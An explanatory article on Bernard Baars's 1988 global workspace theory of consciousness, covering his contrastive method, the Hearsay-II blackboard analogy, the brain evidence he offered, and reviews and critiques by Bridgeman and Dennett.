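# Bernard Baars's "A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness" (1988) and the original global workspace theory

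## What did Baars want to explain, and how did he compare conscious with unconscious processes?

Global workspace theory is a psychological theory of human consciousness that describes the mind as a collection of specialized unconscious processors, each of which does one job well. The processors exchange information through a small shared memory, the global workspace, and a person is conscious of whatever the workspace is currently broadcasting to all of them. The psychologist Bernard Baars published the central idea in a 1983 book chapter and gave the theory its first book-length statement in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988). Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues later built on the theory to develop a separate one, a brain model called the global neuronal workspace.

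Baars's 424-page book, published by Cambridge University Press, develops seven models in succession over eleven chapters. The first model contains only the processors and the workspace, and the later ones add unconscious background knowledge, goals, voluntary control, attention and the self.

The book opens with everyday observations. Someone reading a page is conscious of the words and perhaps of an inner voice, but not of the pressure of the chair or the grammatical analysis that makes each sentence intelligible, though there is good evidence that the nervous system is processing all of these. Baars asked what makes some of these processes conscious and others not, and what role the difference plays in how the nervous system works. He was also struck by how little people can be conscious of at once. The cerebral cortex has about 55 billion neurons by the estimate he used, yet people can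 hold only about seven unrelated words or numbers in mind while rehearsing them, and three or four if something prevents rehearsal.

For much of the twentieth century psychologists had avoided such questions. Earlier, the discipline's founders, Wilhelm Wundt and William James, had defined psychology as the study of conscious experience. But James also insisted that every psychological fact must come down to conscious experience, and he denied that unconscious mental processes exist. From about 1913, the behaviorists ruled consciousness out of science, and John Watson called it "nothing but the soul of theology". They dropped unconscious processes too. Baars thought both positions had kept psychologists from comparing conscious processes with similar unconscious ones.

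Cognitive psychology, which displaced behaviorism in the decades before the book, removed that obstacle almost by accident. Its vocabulary of representation, storage and retrieval applies equally to conscious and unconscious events. Cognitive psychologists also routinely asked people what they had just seen or remembered, though they rarely called this a question about consciousness. Baars noted that the twenty-volume *Handbook of Perception* of the 1970s had only one index entry for "consciousness", a historical one. He proposed that researchers infer consciousness from public evidence and then try to explain it, as earlier scientists had done with the atom and the gene.

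### The working definition

Baars needed a rule for deciding when a conscious event has occurred. In section 1.2.1 of the book, he counts people as conscious of an event if they say immediately afterwards that they were conscious of it and someone else can check that their report is accurate. For example, people who report a banana when shown a banana, but not when shown an apple, count as conscious of the banana.

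Neither part of the test is enough alone. People sometimes sincerely report memories, images and intentions that they demonstrably did not have. Accuracy without a report is not enough either, because unconscious processes can be very accurate. In an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, the time people took to rotate a mental image rose linearly with the angle of rotation, but this does not show that they were conscious of the image at every angle. Visual illusions pass the test although they misrepresent the world, because researchers need to verify only the experience, and observers agree closely about what an illusion looks like. Most dreams fail the test, which Baars accepted because he would rather miss some real experiences than count some that never happened.

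The standard for unconscious events is just as strict. There must be strong evidence that the process takes place, and people must be unable to report it at will even under the best conditions. Grammatical analysis qualifies because even professional linguists cannot report their own. Baars wanted to begin with clear cases and leave doubtful ones for later, such as subliminal perception and blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex can identify objects they say they do not see. He pointed out that Newton worked out the composition of light with prisms before anyone tackled color filters.

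Baars illustrated the two criteria with an experiment on brief vision. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) showed five trained subjects cards of letters for a twentieth of a second. When asked to write down every letter, they averaged about 4.3, almost regardless of how many were on the card. Subjects in such experiments insist that they have seen more than they can report, so they meet the first criterion for the whole card but not the second.

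Sperling avoided the problem by asking for only part of the card. Just after the symbols vanished, subjects heard a high, middle or low tone that indicated which row to write down. They could not know beforehand which row they would be asked for, so their accuracy on that row sampled what they had available from all the rows. With twelve symbols in three rows of four, the estimate was 9.1 symbols, about twice what the same people could write down when asked for everything. The surplus faded quickly. When the tone came one second after the symbols vanished, accuracy fell to 38 percent, or between four and five symbols.

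Baars wrongly says that the cue picked out a single letter, and his figure caption describes a bar marker appearing just below it. That method comes from a 1961 experiment by Averbach and Coriell, which Haber and Standing (1969) describe and partly repeat in *Location of errors with a post-stimulus indicator*. Sixteen letters appeared in two rows of eight, followed by a bar beside one position. Sampling works with either cue, so the mistake does not damage the argument. Baars's conclusion that subjects have momentary conscious access to every element of the display is less secure. Sperling's figure for the largest display is about three quarters of the symbols, although he regarded it as a lower bound. A letter can also be available without being conscious. Baars himself says in section 1.3.3 that someone absorbed in a book can sometimes recover, a few seconds later, a remark they did not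 consciously hear. The tones show that the information was available, but only the subjects' reports indicate that it was conscious.

Researchers have not found a way to do without introspective reports. These still have priority among the kinds of behavior used to track consciousness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness*.

### Matched pairs

Baars called his method contrastive analysis. The researcher pairs a clearly conscious event with an unconscious one that resembles it as closely as possible, ideally the same content in the same person at another time, and asks what else differs between them. Because nobody can report the unconscious event, the researcher must first prove in some other way that it exists. An ordinary hearing experiment might compare a 20-decibel sound with a 30-decibel one, both of which the listener hears. A contrastive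 analysis in effect makes consciousness the variable, by comparing a 30-decibel sound when it is new with the same sound after the listener has stopped noticing it.

One pair proves little, and Baars's plan was to collect many and demand a theory that fits them all. A Baars (1997), in *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory*, summary still presents the theory as an attempt to account for a large set of such pairs. The first set, in Table 1.1 of the book, concerns perception. On one side are the things people perceive. On the other are several kinds of processing that people do not experience:

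- A repeated sound that the listener no longer notices.
- The meaning of an ambiguous word that did not come to mind. People are conscious of one meaning at a time, but there is evidence that the other is also represented.
- Speech arriving at an ear the listener is ignoring. In MacKay's 1973 experiment people repeated aloud a sentence about standing near the bank. The word "river" in the other ear pushed them towards one reading of "bank", and "money" pushed them towards the other.
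- Stimuli too faint or too brief to see, or blotted out by a mask.

The last of these, subliminal perception, fits poorly with the rule about clear cases, because Baars had just proposed to postpone it. He admits that the evidence for it is controversial, and he also cites a critic, Holender, who disputes the evidence on ignored speech.

Baars returned repeatedly to an imagery experiment that Pani published in 1982, and called it in many ways a prototype. Pani's subjects memorized a series of arbitrary shapes, each only slightly different from its neighbors. They then kept one shape in mind, looked at two others, and chose the one that was more like it. Pani also asked how conscious they were of the mental image as they worked. Their awareness of it fell steadily with practice, even over 18 trials, with a correlation of about -.90 between awareness and practice, while their responses became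 faster and more accurate. When Pani made the choice harder by making the two figures more alike, they tended to become conscious of the image again.

Something about the remembered shape evidently still guided people's choices after the image had faded. Baars took it to be an unconscious representation of the same shape and asked how it differed from the conscious image. The image returns when the task becomes harder, which supports his comparison because it suggests that awareness depends on how predictable the task is and does not simply fade with time. However, people who have had some practice may stop using an image and rely on a shortcut, in which case Baars would be comparing two different representations. Accuracy also cannot confirm the reports of awareness, because it stays high whether or not people report an image. The reports are credible because they change in an orderly way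 with practice and difficulty.

For the repeated sound, Baars relied on an argument by the Russian physiologist Y. N. Sokolov. When an animal detects something new, it turns its eyes, ears and nose towards it, and its heart rate, breathing, pupils and brain activity change. Physiologists call this the orienting response. If the new thing is a one-second burst of noise that repeats after every two seconds of silence, the response gradually disappears, which is called habituation, and people who hear the noise stop noticing it. The animal orients again if the noise gets louder or softer, moves or changes pitch, or if the silence gets shorter. To detect the change, its nervous system must compare the new noise with the old one. The old noise has gone, so the nervous system must have kept a model of it, and since a change in any of these features sets off the response, the model must include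 them all.

A change in information restores the response. Sokolov argued against the simpler explanation that the neurons detecting the noise are tired. Tired neurons might respond again to a louder or longer noise, which would stimulate them more strongly, but they should not respond to a weaker one. In fact, a softer or shorter burst also brings the response back, and so does the absence of an expected burst, which delivers no energy at all. The same facts count against the idea that the brain merely raises its threshold for hearing.

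This is a strong argument for an unconscious representation. It is weaker as a contrast between conscious and unconscious processes, because animals cannot give the reports that Baars's definition requires. The link to awareness comes from people's familiar experience of no longer noticing a steady noise, which Sokolov did not measure.

Baars used these pairs to argue that activation, roughly the strength of a mental content, is not enough to make that content conscious. This contradicts a popular idea, dating back to Johann Herbart in 1824, that a content becomes conscious when its activation crosses a threshold. As cyclists improve, for example, they stop being conscious of the details of riding. Yet those details remain readily available, which is hard to explain if their activation is low. If their activation is high, then something else must be needed for consciousness. Baars kept activation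 as a necessary condition and looked for others, including that a conscious event must carry new information.

### Specialized processors

Baars attributed the mind's many unconscious activities to processors, which he defined as relatively unified sets of processes that work together to serve one function. He argued that the nervous system contains a great many of them. Some of his evidence is anatomical, since small areas of the brain often have narrow functions. Much of it comes from psychology experiments and everyday mistakes.

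In Sternberg's 1966 experiment on memory scanning, people held a short list of digits in mind, such as 8, 5, 2, 9, 1, 3, and then decided whether a test digit was on it. The time they needed depended on the length of the list but not on the digit's position in it. They seemed to keep searching after they had found the answer, which one psychologist at the time called "a crazy system". Baars thought this was reasonable if an unconscious processor does the searching, because letting it run to the end demands little of the person. He added that people do stop deliberate searches once they find the answer. But he also quotes a description of automatic skills as free of capacity limits, and a search that takes longer with every added item does not obviously fit that description.

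Experiments on word meanings give him stronger evidence. A listener hears "They all rose", where "rose" can only be a verb, and then decides as fast as possible whether a string of letters is an English word. If the sentence had already settled the meaning, "stood" should get a quicker answer than "flower". But there is no difference for the first few hundred milliseconds, and the sentence takes effect only later. The process that looks up meanings apparently runs briefly on its own, without using information available elsewhere in the mind.

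James Reason collected examples of action slips. One person picked up a ringing telephone and shouted "Come in" after a morning of knocks at the office door. Another opened a tin of rice pudding and offered it to the cat. These are anecdotes, but in each one the misplaced action is complete, smoothly executed, and would have been right in another situation. This suggests that ordinary behavior is made up of such actions.

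Section 1.4.5 describes what the processors have in common. Each acts as a unit while working, but can break up and recombine with others. Someone getting off a bicycle, for example, uses the same balance and vision for walking as they did for riding. Processors can therefore contain smaller processors and belong to larger ones. They handle details without central direction. They can adapt to new input only within narrow limits, so a processor for grammar is of little use for vision. Goals activate them, which is why only someone who knows what a person was trying to do can recognize a slip. Their workings are neither conscious nor under voluntary control, so most people can wiggle a little finger without knowing that the muscles that move it are in the forearm.

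Baars says almost nothing about how any particular processor works inside. He treats processors as the building blocks of his architecture, and in Chapter 2 he makes a further comparison, between conscious processes and these unconscious processors, on six capabilities.

### What else might differ

A weakness of the method, which Baars acknowledges in section 1.2.6, is that a pair may differ in more than consciousness. Automatic skills may be unconscious because the brain stores them in a procedural format inaccessible to consciousness, as the psychologist John Anderson's work suggested. A subliminal stimulus may go unnoticed because the neural activity it causes is too brief, rather than because the stimulus is faint. Ideally, Baars says, researchers would test every such alternative. Meanwhile, he looks for the smallest set of principles that accounts for the large body of existing evidence,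 and leaves every explanation open to revision. He also hopes that strong evidence in one area will make up for weak evidence in another.

That is a fair answer, but using many pairs protects against a hidden difference only if the pairs do not share it. Several of Baars's pairs do share one, because Pani's fading image, the scanning of memorized digits and the cyclist's skill all involve practice, which changes speed and effort, and possibly the format of what is stored, along with awareness. The pairs that involve no practice within the experiment, such as the two meanings of an ambiguous word or the speech in the ignored ear, are therefore better evidence for him, although he marks the second as disputed.

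Reporting is harder to separate out because it is part of the definition. People can report every event on the conscious side and none on the unconscious side, so a difference found in all the pairs might reflect the ability to report rather than the experience. Baars recognized that a report is a further mental act about an earlier one, and that people absorbed in a film are conscious without reporting anything. He regarded the definition as a starting point. He suggested that if someone found a neural event that always accompanied reportable experience, it might also identify conscious experience when people cannot report it, and in time replace the definition.

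## How does the global workspace work, and what did it take from AI?

Specialized processors that mostly work alone need a way to combine their information when a problem is too new or ambiguous for any one of them. Baars took his solution from artificial intelligence. In the 1970s, Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built speech-recognition programs called Hearsay, in which separate modules exchanged information through a shared memory. Baars proposed that the nervous system is organized similarly.

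The idea of competing modules was older. In the late 1950s Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a model of pattern recognition made up of "demons". Some demons detect simple features, such as a line. Others each stand for a letter and "shout" louder when more of that letter's features are present, and a decision demon picks the loudest. Evidence in Pandemonium passes upwards, from features to letters to the decision, while in Hearsay it also passes down, so a guess about grammar can change a guess about a sound.

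### The blackboard in Hearsay

Speech is hard for a computer to understand because most words have no silence between them and the same stretch of sound can fit several words. Reddy's group demonstrated a speech-understanding system called Hearsay-I in 1972. The September 1976 version of its successor, Hearsay-II, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe the system's modules as independent programs, called knowledge sources, that each do one job, such as classifying sounds, recognizing words or parsing phrases. The knowledge sources communicate through a shared database called the blackboard, which has separate levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry is a hypothesis about one stretch of the recording, with a start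 time, an end time and a credibility rating.

A cycle begins when a knowledge source writes a hypothesis on the blackboard, for example that a certain syllable occurred at a certain moment. A monitoring program detects the change and alerts the knowledge sources that are set up to respond to changes of that kind. Each of them checks whether it can contribute and, if so, adds a proposed action to a queue. A scheduler estimates how useful each queued action would be and runs the one with the highest estimate. That action might propose a word containing the syllable, predict an adjacent word or change a rating, and the result starts the next cycle. No knowledge source needs any information about the others.

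Erman and colleagues trace how the program recognized one 2.25-second question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The program first proposed 90 words, of which 86 were wrong. From these it built four starting fragments, including "are" at the beginning and "and Feldman" at the end. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and the sounds ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" rated highest, well above the correct word, "any". But "Feigenbaum" fitted in front of "and Feldman", "by" fitted in front of that, and "any" then connected the two ends into a complete sentence. The program discarded several dozen rivals and tried a few more, including "are Reddy cited by". It settled on the right answer because evidence from the other end of the sentence made up for the poor rating of "any".

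At the end of 1976, Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. On 23 new sentences, it misunderstood 9 percent and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. Baars writes that the program could understand any male speaker, but Erman and colleagues report results for only one speaker. They had tuned the program to that speaker's voice with 20 to 30 training sentences.

### Model 1

Baars called the simplest version of his theory, with only the processors and the workspace, Model 1. It works as follows:

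1. Input processors try to get a message into the workspace. Those with compatible information cooperate, and the others compete with them.
2. A coalition succeeds and places one internally consistent message there. In Baars's diagram the coalition has four members.
3. The workspace broadcasts the message to all the processors.
4. The processors that can use the message respond to it, and the rest ignore it. Nobody assigns the work.

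The responding processors may then support the message, oppose it or offer another. Baars suggests this could work like a vote, with each processor adding activation to the current message or taking some away. The message fades if its total activation falls too low or a rival's rises above it. He puts the shortest cycle at roughly a tenth of a second, based on Arthur Blumenthal's review of how close in time two stimuli must be for people to experience them as one.

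Baars compares the arrangement to an auditorium full of experts who speak different technical languages and can communicate with each other only by writing on one large blackboard. This is slow for routine tasks but useful when nobody can say in advance whose knowledge will matter, as with a new problem, poor information or an ambiguity. Megaphones would work as well as the blackboard if they were wired so that switching one on switched the others off. Baars claims only that consciousness is associated with a global workspace or something that functions like one.

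Section 2.3.2 of the book illustrates the process with the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream", heard as an unbroken string of sounds. Baars writes the analysis as a conversation between experts. The vocabulary expert finds that the opening could be "I" or "ice", and the syntax expert prefers "I" because few sentences begin with "ice". After "I scream", the syntax expert expects "at", but the next word is "you", so it starts again and treats "I scream" as a complete clause. The semantics expert infers excitement, probably fear, while the pragmatics expert notices that nobody is screaming and suspects a joke. When the opening sounds return after "for", the syntax expert needs a noun and rejects "I". The vocabulary expert offers "ice", "cream" follows, and a facial processor starts a small smile. The same sounds are read first as "I scream" and later as "ice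 cream", and no single expert could have chosen correctly both times.

This example shows well why the experts need each other, but it fits Hearsay better than Model 1. If everything in the workspace is conscious, and the experts exchange their guesses there, a listener should be aware of considering "ice" and rejecting it at the start of the rhyme, but few people are. Baars says that the sound is conscious and adds that the guesses might travel through more direct channels. In that case, much of the exchange that the example seems to place in the workspace happens in private channels.

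### The six contrasts

Baars tested Model 1 against a second set of contrasts, in the book's Table 2.1, between what conscious processes and unconscious processors can do.

| | Conscious processes | Unconscious processors | Model 1's account of the conscious side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Slow, easily disturbed, prone to error | Fast and accurate at their own task | A message needs at least the tacit consent of many processors |
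| Range | Almost any content | Narrow | Many different processors can supply messages |
| Relation to other contents | Can link arbitrary contents; sensitive to context | Isolated and autonomous | Processors can compare messages that arrive close together |
| Consistency | One coherent interpretation at a time | Can contradict one another | Opposition drives out a message that conflicts with others |
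| Seriality | One thing after another | Can work in parallel | Messages that cannot merge must take turns |
| Capacity | Small | Very large when taken together | The current message keeps the others out |

The model explains less than the table suggests. Baars himself says that most of the unconscious column is already assumed in the idea of a distributed system of specialists. The model's value therefore depends mainly on how well it explains the conscious column.

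On efficiency, Baars asks the reader to work out (9 × 325)/4 while doing every step consciously, which he doubts anyone can do. He also compares the fastest simple reactions, at about 100 milliseconds, with the 20-millisecond difference in vocal cord timing that separates "pah" from "bah". The arithmetic is the better example because these two times measure different things. A reaction time covers everything from the stimulus to the movement, while the 20 milliseconds are one detail of a movement already under way.

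The evidence that processors have a narrow range is weaker. Langer and Imber found that people who had practiced a task until it was automatic could no longer accurately estimate how many steps it had. These people had lost access to the steps, but this does not show that the processor doing the task was narrow.

For his account of relations between conscious contents, Baars relies on an experiment by Dawson and Furedy. People heard a tone in background noise, followed by a moderate electric shock. Normally they learn within several trials that the tone predicts the shock, and their skin conductivity rises when they hear it. Another group had the same tones and shocks but was told that the task was to detect the tone and that each shock only marked the start of a new trial. This group never learned the connection, although its members were conscious of both events. Baars concludes that people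 must be conscious of the relationship as well as of the two things related. Model 1 accounts for only part of this. The workspace would have broadcast the tone and then the shock in both groups, giving both the same opportunity to connect them. The groups differed in how they understood the situation, and Baars adds a place for that only in later models, through what he calls contexts, lasting unconscious systems that shape conscious experience without becoming conscious themselves.

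### Why only one message at a time

Baars derives both seriality and limited capacity from consistency. His main illustration is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces can appear to be in front. People see one version and then the other, but never a mixture in which one corner of the front face is nearer than the rest, since no rigid cube could look like that. Likewise, people seem to be conscious of only one meaning of an ambiguous word such as "book" at a time.

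In Model 1, a message that meets strong opposition cannot stay in the workspace. The two views of the cube oppose each other, so they must appear in turn. A great many processors hold information that conflicts with the current message, and because all of it has to wait, a huge system of parallel processors has a narrow conscious channel.

The argument works for contents that contradict each other but is less convincing for contents that are merely unrelated. Baars emphasizes that any conscious event interferes with any other. In his example, seeing a star on a dark night disturbs voluntary control of a thumb muscle, although the two are not inconsistent. To cover such cases, he also argues in section 2.7.2 that there is only one "system as a whole", so if every part of it must be able to receive the same message, only one message can go out at a time. This explains the interference between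 unrelated contents only if the channel cannot carry two of them at once. Baars says he cannot settle whether it can, and assumes a single message for simplicity.

Baars considers the objection that people watching a football game seem to be conscious of a whole stadium. He replies that the scene is organized, so each part helps predict the rest, and that the eyes collect it over many separate fixations. When people glance at a scatter of small unrelated objects, they can take in only about four to six. The reply is reasonable, but the model does not predict that number. Baars also concedes that the usual limit of about seven rehearsed items in short-term memory does not obviously follow from the model.

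### A filter on distribution

Limited capacity had already led psychologists to think of attention as a filter. In experiments that Donald Broadbent made famous in the 1950s, people repeated aloud the speech they heard in one ear and noticed little more than a vague voice in the other. Broadbent concluded that a filter keeps out most of the input so the brain doesn't have to process it.

Later results made this hard to maintain. Moray found in 1959 that people often notice their own name in the ignored ear, so something must already have identified it. In MacKay's "bank" experiment, the meaning of the ignored word "river" or "money" had apparently registered too. If the brain analyzes ignored speech, the filter saves no work. The psychologist Michael Wapner called this the filter paradox.

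Baars resolved it by moving the filter, so that consciousness limits the distribution of information within the nervous system rather than its entry. He compares the nervous system to a country with one television station. The station analyzes all the reports it receives from correspondents, wire services and foreign newspapers, but broadcasts only a few. To the viewers, it looks as if the rest never arrived. On this view, processors analyze both "river" and "bank", but only "bank" is broadcast to the whole system.

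MacKay's result supports this for single words, if it holds up against critics of such experiments. It also shows that one content can affect others without being broadcast, which Model 1 allows because processors can interact locally. But Baars went further in 1988, writing that automatic systems apparently analyze both conscious and unconscious stimuli "quite completely". By 2002 he described unconscious processing of input as quite limited, and noted that nobody had shown effects of multiple-word messages in the ignored ear. If so, some filtering happens before the broadcast.

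### Where the analogy breaks

Hearsay-II's blackboard held many rival hypotheses at once, including dozens of incompatible words for the same fraction of a second of speech, whereas Baars's workspace holds one consistent message and keeps its rivals out. This is the difference that matters most to Baars's theory. Hearsay-II's designers intended the blackboard to work this way. Erman and Lesser (1975), in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources of Knowledge*, present its ability to handle "competing and overlapping partial solutions" together as an advantage.

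Hearsay-II also didn't broadcast in Baars's sense. Any knowledge source could read the blackboard, but the monitor alerted only those registered for the kind of change that had occurred. In Model 1, the message goes to every processor, and each determines whether the message is relevant to it.

Hearsay-II had a central scheduler, whereas Baars writes that a true distributed system has no central executive and that the processors keep the initiative. Erman and colleagues deny that Hearsay-II had a "central sequencing mechanism", by which they mean that changes on the blackboard, not a fixed program, determined which knowledge sources became candidates to act. The scheduler then ranked the candidates and chose among them. In one experiment, the program got 29 percent of sentences wrong with the scheduler's priorities and 48 percent without them, and the priorities more than halved the processing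 time. The scheduler was a limited executive because it had no built-in knowledge of particular knowledge sources and relied on general descriptions of what each action would probably do. A contest of activation among processors might do the same job, but Hearsay-II provides no evidence that it would.

The two systems also have different bottlenecks. In Hearsay-II computing time is scarce, and Erman and colleagues use the term "selective attention" for the scheduler's choice of which action gets it. Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, presented Hearsay-II as a design suited to machines with several processors, which would ease that shortage. In Baars's theory the processors already run in parallel, and the shared memory is scarce. Hearsay-II therefore supports his claim that specialists with a common memory can solve problems that none of them could solve alone,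 but not his claim that this memory must be small, which rests on his own arguments about consistency and on the psychological evidence.

### Harpy

Baars also drew a lesson from Harpy, Hearsay's rival program at Carnegie Mellon. In his account, the researchers improved Hearsay's acoustic module until it could solve by itself the problems that had required help from syntax and semantics. They then built Harpy around that module and gave up the cooperative design. He compares this with learning a skill, which at first needs many processors and conscious effort but later needs only one efficient specialist.

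The history differs from his account, which cites a 1975 paper by Erman and Lesser that appeared before the 1976 tests comparing Harpy and Hearsay-II. According to Erman and colleagues, both programs measured the sound and divided it into segments in exactly the same way. Harpy's innovation was a single network, built before anyone spoke, that combined the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how neighboring words run together. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. To recognize a sentence, Harpy looked for the path through the network that best matched the sounds. It misunderstood 5 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues attribute its accuracy mainly to a wider search, better rules for word boundaries and more thorough tuning.

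So syntax was still necessary, but the programmers had built it in. The comparison with skills still holds in a modified form, because Erman and colleagues also say that a flexible system may no longer be needed once someone has found a satisfactory method and compiled it. Baars allows for this when he says the new specialist may take over parts of existing processors. But people designed Harpy. It did not develop from Hearsay-II through practice, so its history does not explain how a brain could make the same change by itself.

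Baars still considered Hearsay the more interesting psychological model, because it showed how to approach a problem before anyone has a ready method. Newell instead analyzed Harpy as a model of how people understand speech. Other researchers had applied the blackboard design to human reading and planning. In 2002 Baars credited Newell and his colleagues with first showing how useful a global workspace could be, but added that their tradition had never made the empirical connection with consciousness. This criticism is fair if it refers only to empirical work. John Anderson's ACT* model developed partly from the rule-based systems that Newell pioneered in psychology, and, as Baars had noted in 1988, Anderson had already suggested that its working memory was closely related to conscious experience.

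## What evidence supported the theory, and how did reviewers and critics respond?

In Model 1, a conscious message goes out to essentially every part of the nervous system. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which researchers later used to look for such a spread of activity in healthy people, did not exist in 1988. In section 2.5, Baars instead gave six arguments, several based on what people can do with a conscious stimulus.

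### The case for broadcasting

In one argument, Baars noted that unrelated conscious tasks, such as seeing a star and controlling a thumb muscle, interfere with each other. People can also match the intensity of sensations across the senses, for instance by judging when a sound is as loud as a light is bright, and their matches follow mathematical laws. Baars inferred that even very small systems have access to something they all share. But interference shows only that two tasks pass through the same bottleneck, which might send its output to just one place.

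Biofeedback was Baars's most striking example. It uses equipment to turn a bodily signal that people cannot normally sense into one they can see or hear. When experimenters play the electrical activity of a single motor unit (a spinal neuron and the muscle fibers it drives) through a loudspeaker as clicks, people can learn to control that unit within half an hour, and some have learned to produce drumrolls with it. Other researchers trained animals to control single neurons deep in the brain. Baars compared this to finding a child lost in a large city. If a search around home and school fails, it helps to broadcast an appeal to everyone, and only the people who recognize the child respond.

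The range of these results is impressive, but they show only that a conscious signal can come to influence almost any system after training, not that every conscious signal reaches all of them. Section 2.5 also cites no experiment in which people received the same feedback unconsciously, although Baars's own method calls for that comparison. In 2002 he wrote that there was no evidence that unconscious feedback could produce such control.

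People's ability to notice mistakes is better evidence that many processors receive one message. A listener can notice something wrong with a sentence's pronunciation, grammar, meaning, emotional tone or fit with the conversation, and detecting each kind of error requires different knowledge. Baars adds, citing MacKay, that speakers miss their own errors when they are not conscious of what they said. Most of the processors involved deal with speech, however, so the example does not show that the sentence also reaches the rest of the brain.

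The most direct evidence came from E. R. John, who implanted electrodes throughout the brains of cats and showed them a series of bright flashes. He averaged the recordings in step with the flashes to cancel out unrelated activity. At first he found a response everywhere in the brain. As the cats got used to the flashes, the response shrank until it appeared only in the visual pathways. Model 1 would predict this if the cats were conscious of the flashes when they were new but not once they were familiar.

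John did not measure whether the cats were conscious of anything. Baars writes that "we can assume" they were conscious of the flashes at first, because the flashes were new, but cats cannot report what they experience. Habituation also weakens the orienting response, and that response alone changes activity throughout the nervous system. Baars used the response as a separate argument for broadcasting, while conceding that something other than a global message might cause it. An electrode far from the visual system may therefore have picked up a general alerting signal that carried no information about the flash.

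### A brain system for the workspace

Baars's remaining argument, in Chapter 3, concerns a brain system that might do the broadcasting, which he called the extended reticular-thalamic activating system. Its lower part is the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the brainstem and midbrain that receives signals from all the sensory and motor systems. Above it is the thalamus, which relays most sensory information to the cortex. The outer layer of the thalamus may let some signals through and hold others back. Diffuse fibers spread from the thalamus to all parts of the cortex.

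To illustrate how this might work, Baars gives the example of a voice on someone's left and a glass falling on their right. The sensory areas of the cortex analyze both and compete for access to the thalamus, and perhaps to the reticular formation. If the person half expects the glass to fall, the processors that would move a hand to catch it are ready and support the visual message. That message then travels down to the thalamus, which distributes it across the cortex. Benjamin Libet's experiments suggested that a stimulus can take up to half a second to become conscious. Baars therefore added feedback loops to the model and described broadcasting as a "snowballing" process that gathers support.

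The proposal was attractive because it could explain findings from both psychology and neuroscience. Psychologists studying attention found that the mind narrows its input to one stream, whereas neuroscientists recording from alert animals found heightened activity across the whole cortex. A workspace would produce both effects because it selects one message and then sends it throughout the brain.

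The anatomy shows that the system could broadcast, but the evidence linking it to consciousness is mostly about wakefulness. Damage to it can cause coma, and stimulating it arouses the cortex. The reticular formation could therefore be necessary for consciousness without carrying its content. Baars himself compares it to a dimmer switch, which sets the amount of light without directing it, and he assigns the content of consciousness to the cortex.

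Baars also reports other neuroscientists' objections. The reticular formation contains many specific components, so it is not the uniform network that early researchers described. Some animals with almost none of it left still slept, woke, oriented and learned fairly normally. Baars suggests that the outer thalamus may take over if the damage is gradual. He admits that his model has no obvious role for the brain's division into two halves, which extends well below the cortex.

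### The first reviews

The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman reviewed the book for the journal *PSYCHE* in 1996, in *What We Really Know About Consciousness*. He admired the range of evidence Baars had gathered, much of it from researchers who had not thought of themselves as studying consciousness. He wrote that the book showed by example that serious work on the subject was possible, and he expected it to become a benchmark for later theories.

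Bridgeman criticized the book as imprecise. Its diagrams look like engineers' diagrams of information flow, but some boxes have outputs and no inputs, others have inputs and no outputs, and many of their functions are poorly defined. He also considered the explanations post hoc, because Baars had fitted the theory to existing results, but he thought this was unavoidable for a new theory. He was more troubled that the model might be too powerful, since it was "difficult to imagine a situation that the workspace cannot handle".

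One of Bridgeman's own examples shows that this worry is justified. He praises the theory for explaining Sperling's experiment with brief displays of letters, and describes recall as nearly perfect with an immediate cue and random after half a second. In Sperling's actual results, recall was lower than that with an immediate cue and better than chance after half a second. Bridgeman's explanation is that a fast, high-capacity module can save part of the display before it disappears. This would fit his figures and the correct ones equally well, because the model does not specify how much the module saves or how quickly the rest fades.

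Bridgeman also went "a step further" than Baars by arguing that the workspace contains nothing. In Bridgeman's account, the modules inhibit one another directly and the winning module's message goes everywhere, so no separate place has to hold it. Baars had already allowed for this by saying in the book that any arrangement with the same effect as a workspace would do. But that flexibility makes the theory harder to test anatomically, because failing to find a workspace in the brain would not count against it.

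Baars later agreed that the theory had little impact at first. In 2002 he gave three reasons: consciousness was a controversial subject, the evidence was extensive but indirect, and theories that tried to integrate many findings were out of fashion. The first and third reasons concern the scientific climate, but in the second he conceded a weakness in the evidence itself.

### Is there a spectator in the theater?

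Baars calls his theory a modern version of the "Theater Hypothesis", in which conscious contents are like actors on a small lit stage. This metaphor is open to the objection that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne raised against what they called the Cartesian theater in *Time and the Observer* (1992). René Descartes had thought that the soul met the brain at a single point, the pineal gland. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that many scientists who reject the soul still imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. Such an observer would not explain consciousness, because its own consciousness would also need explaining.

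Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, agreed that no such point of convergence exists and denied that any scientist was proposing one. He replied that real theaters do not converge on a point either. Actors, writers and scene designers all contribute to what happens on stage, and the performance then reaches a large audience, whose members each interpret it as best they can. In his theory, the audience is the unconscious processors. He added that people should drop the metaphor if it became misleading.

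Bridgeman concluded in his review that the theory avoids the problem of an inner observer, because the workspace has no homunculus watching the performance. Dennett also came to favor this kind of theory. In 2001 he wrote that theorists were converging on a version of the global neuronal workspace, and he credited Baars with describing much the same consensus in 1988.

But Dennett and Kinsbourne also attacked the idea that a content becomes conscious at a definite moment. If a red spot flashes and a green one flashes nearby shortly afterwards, people see one spot that moves and changes color on the way. They seem to see the change before the green spot has appeared. The brain might delay the experience until it has registered both flashes, or it might let people experience the flashes separately and then revise their memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that nothing could distinguish these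 accounts, and that there is therefore no fact about which is right.

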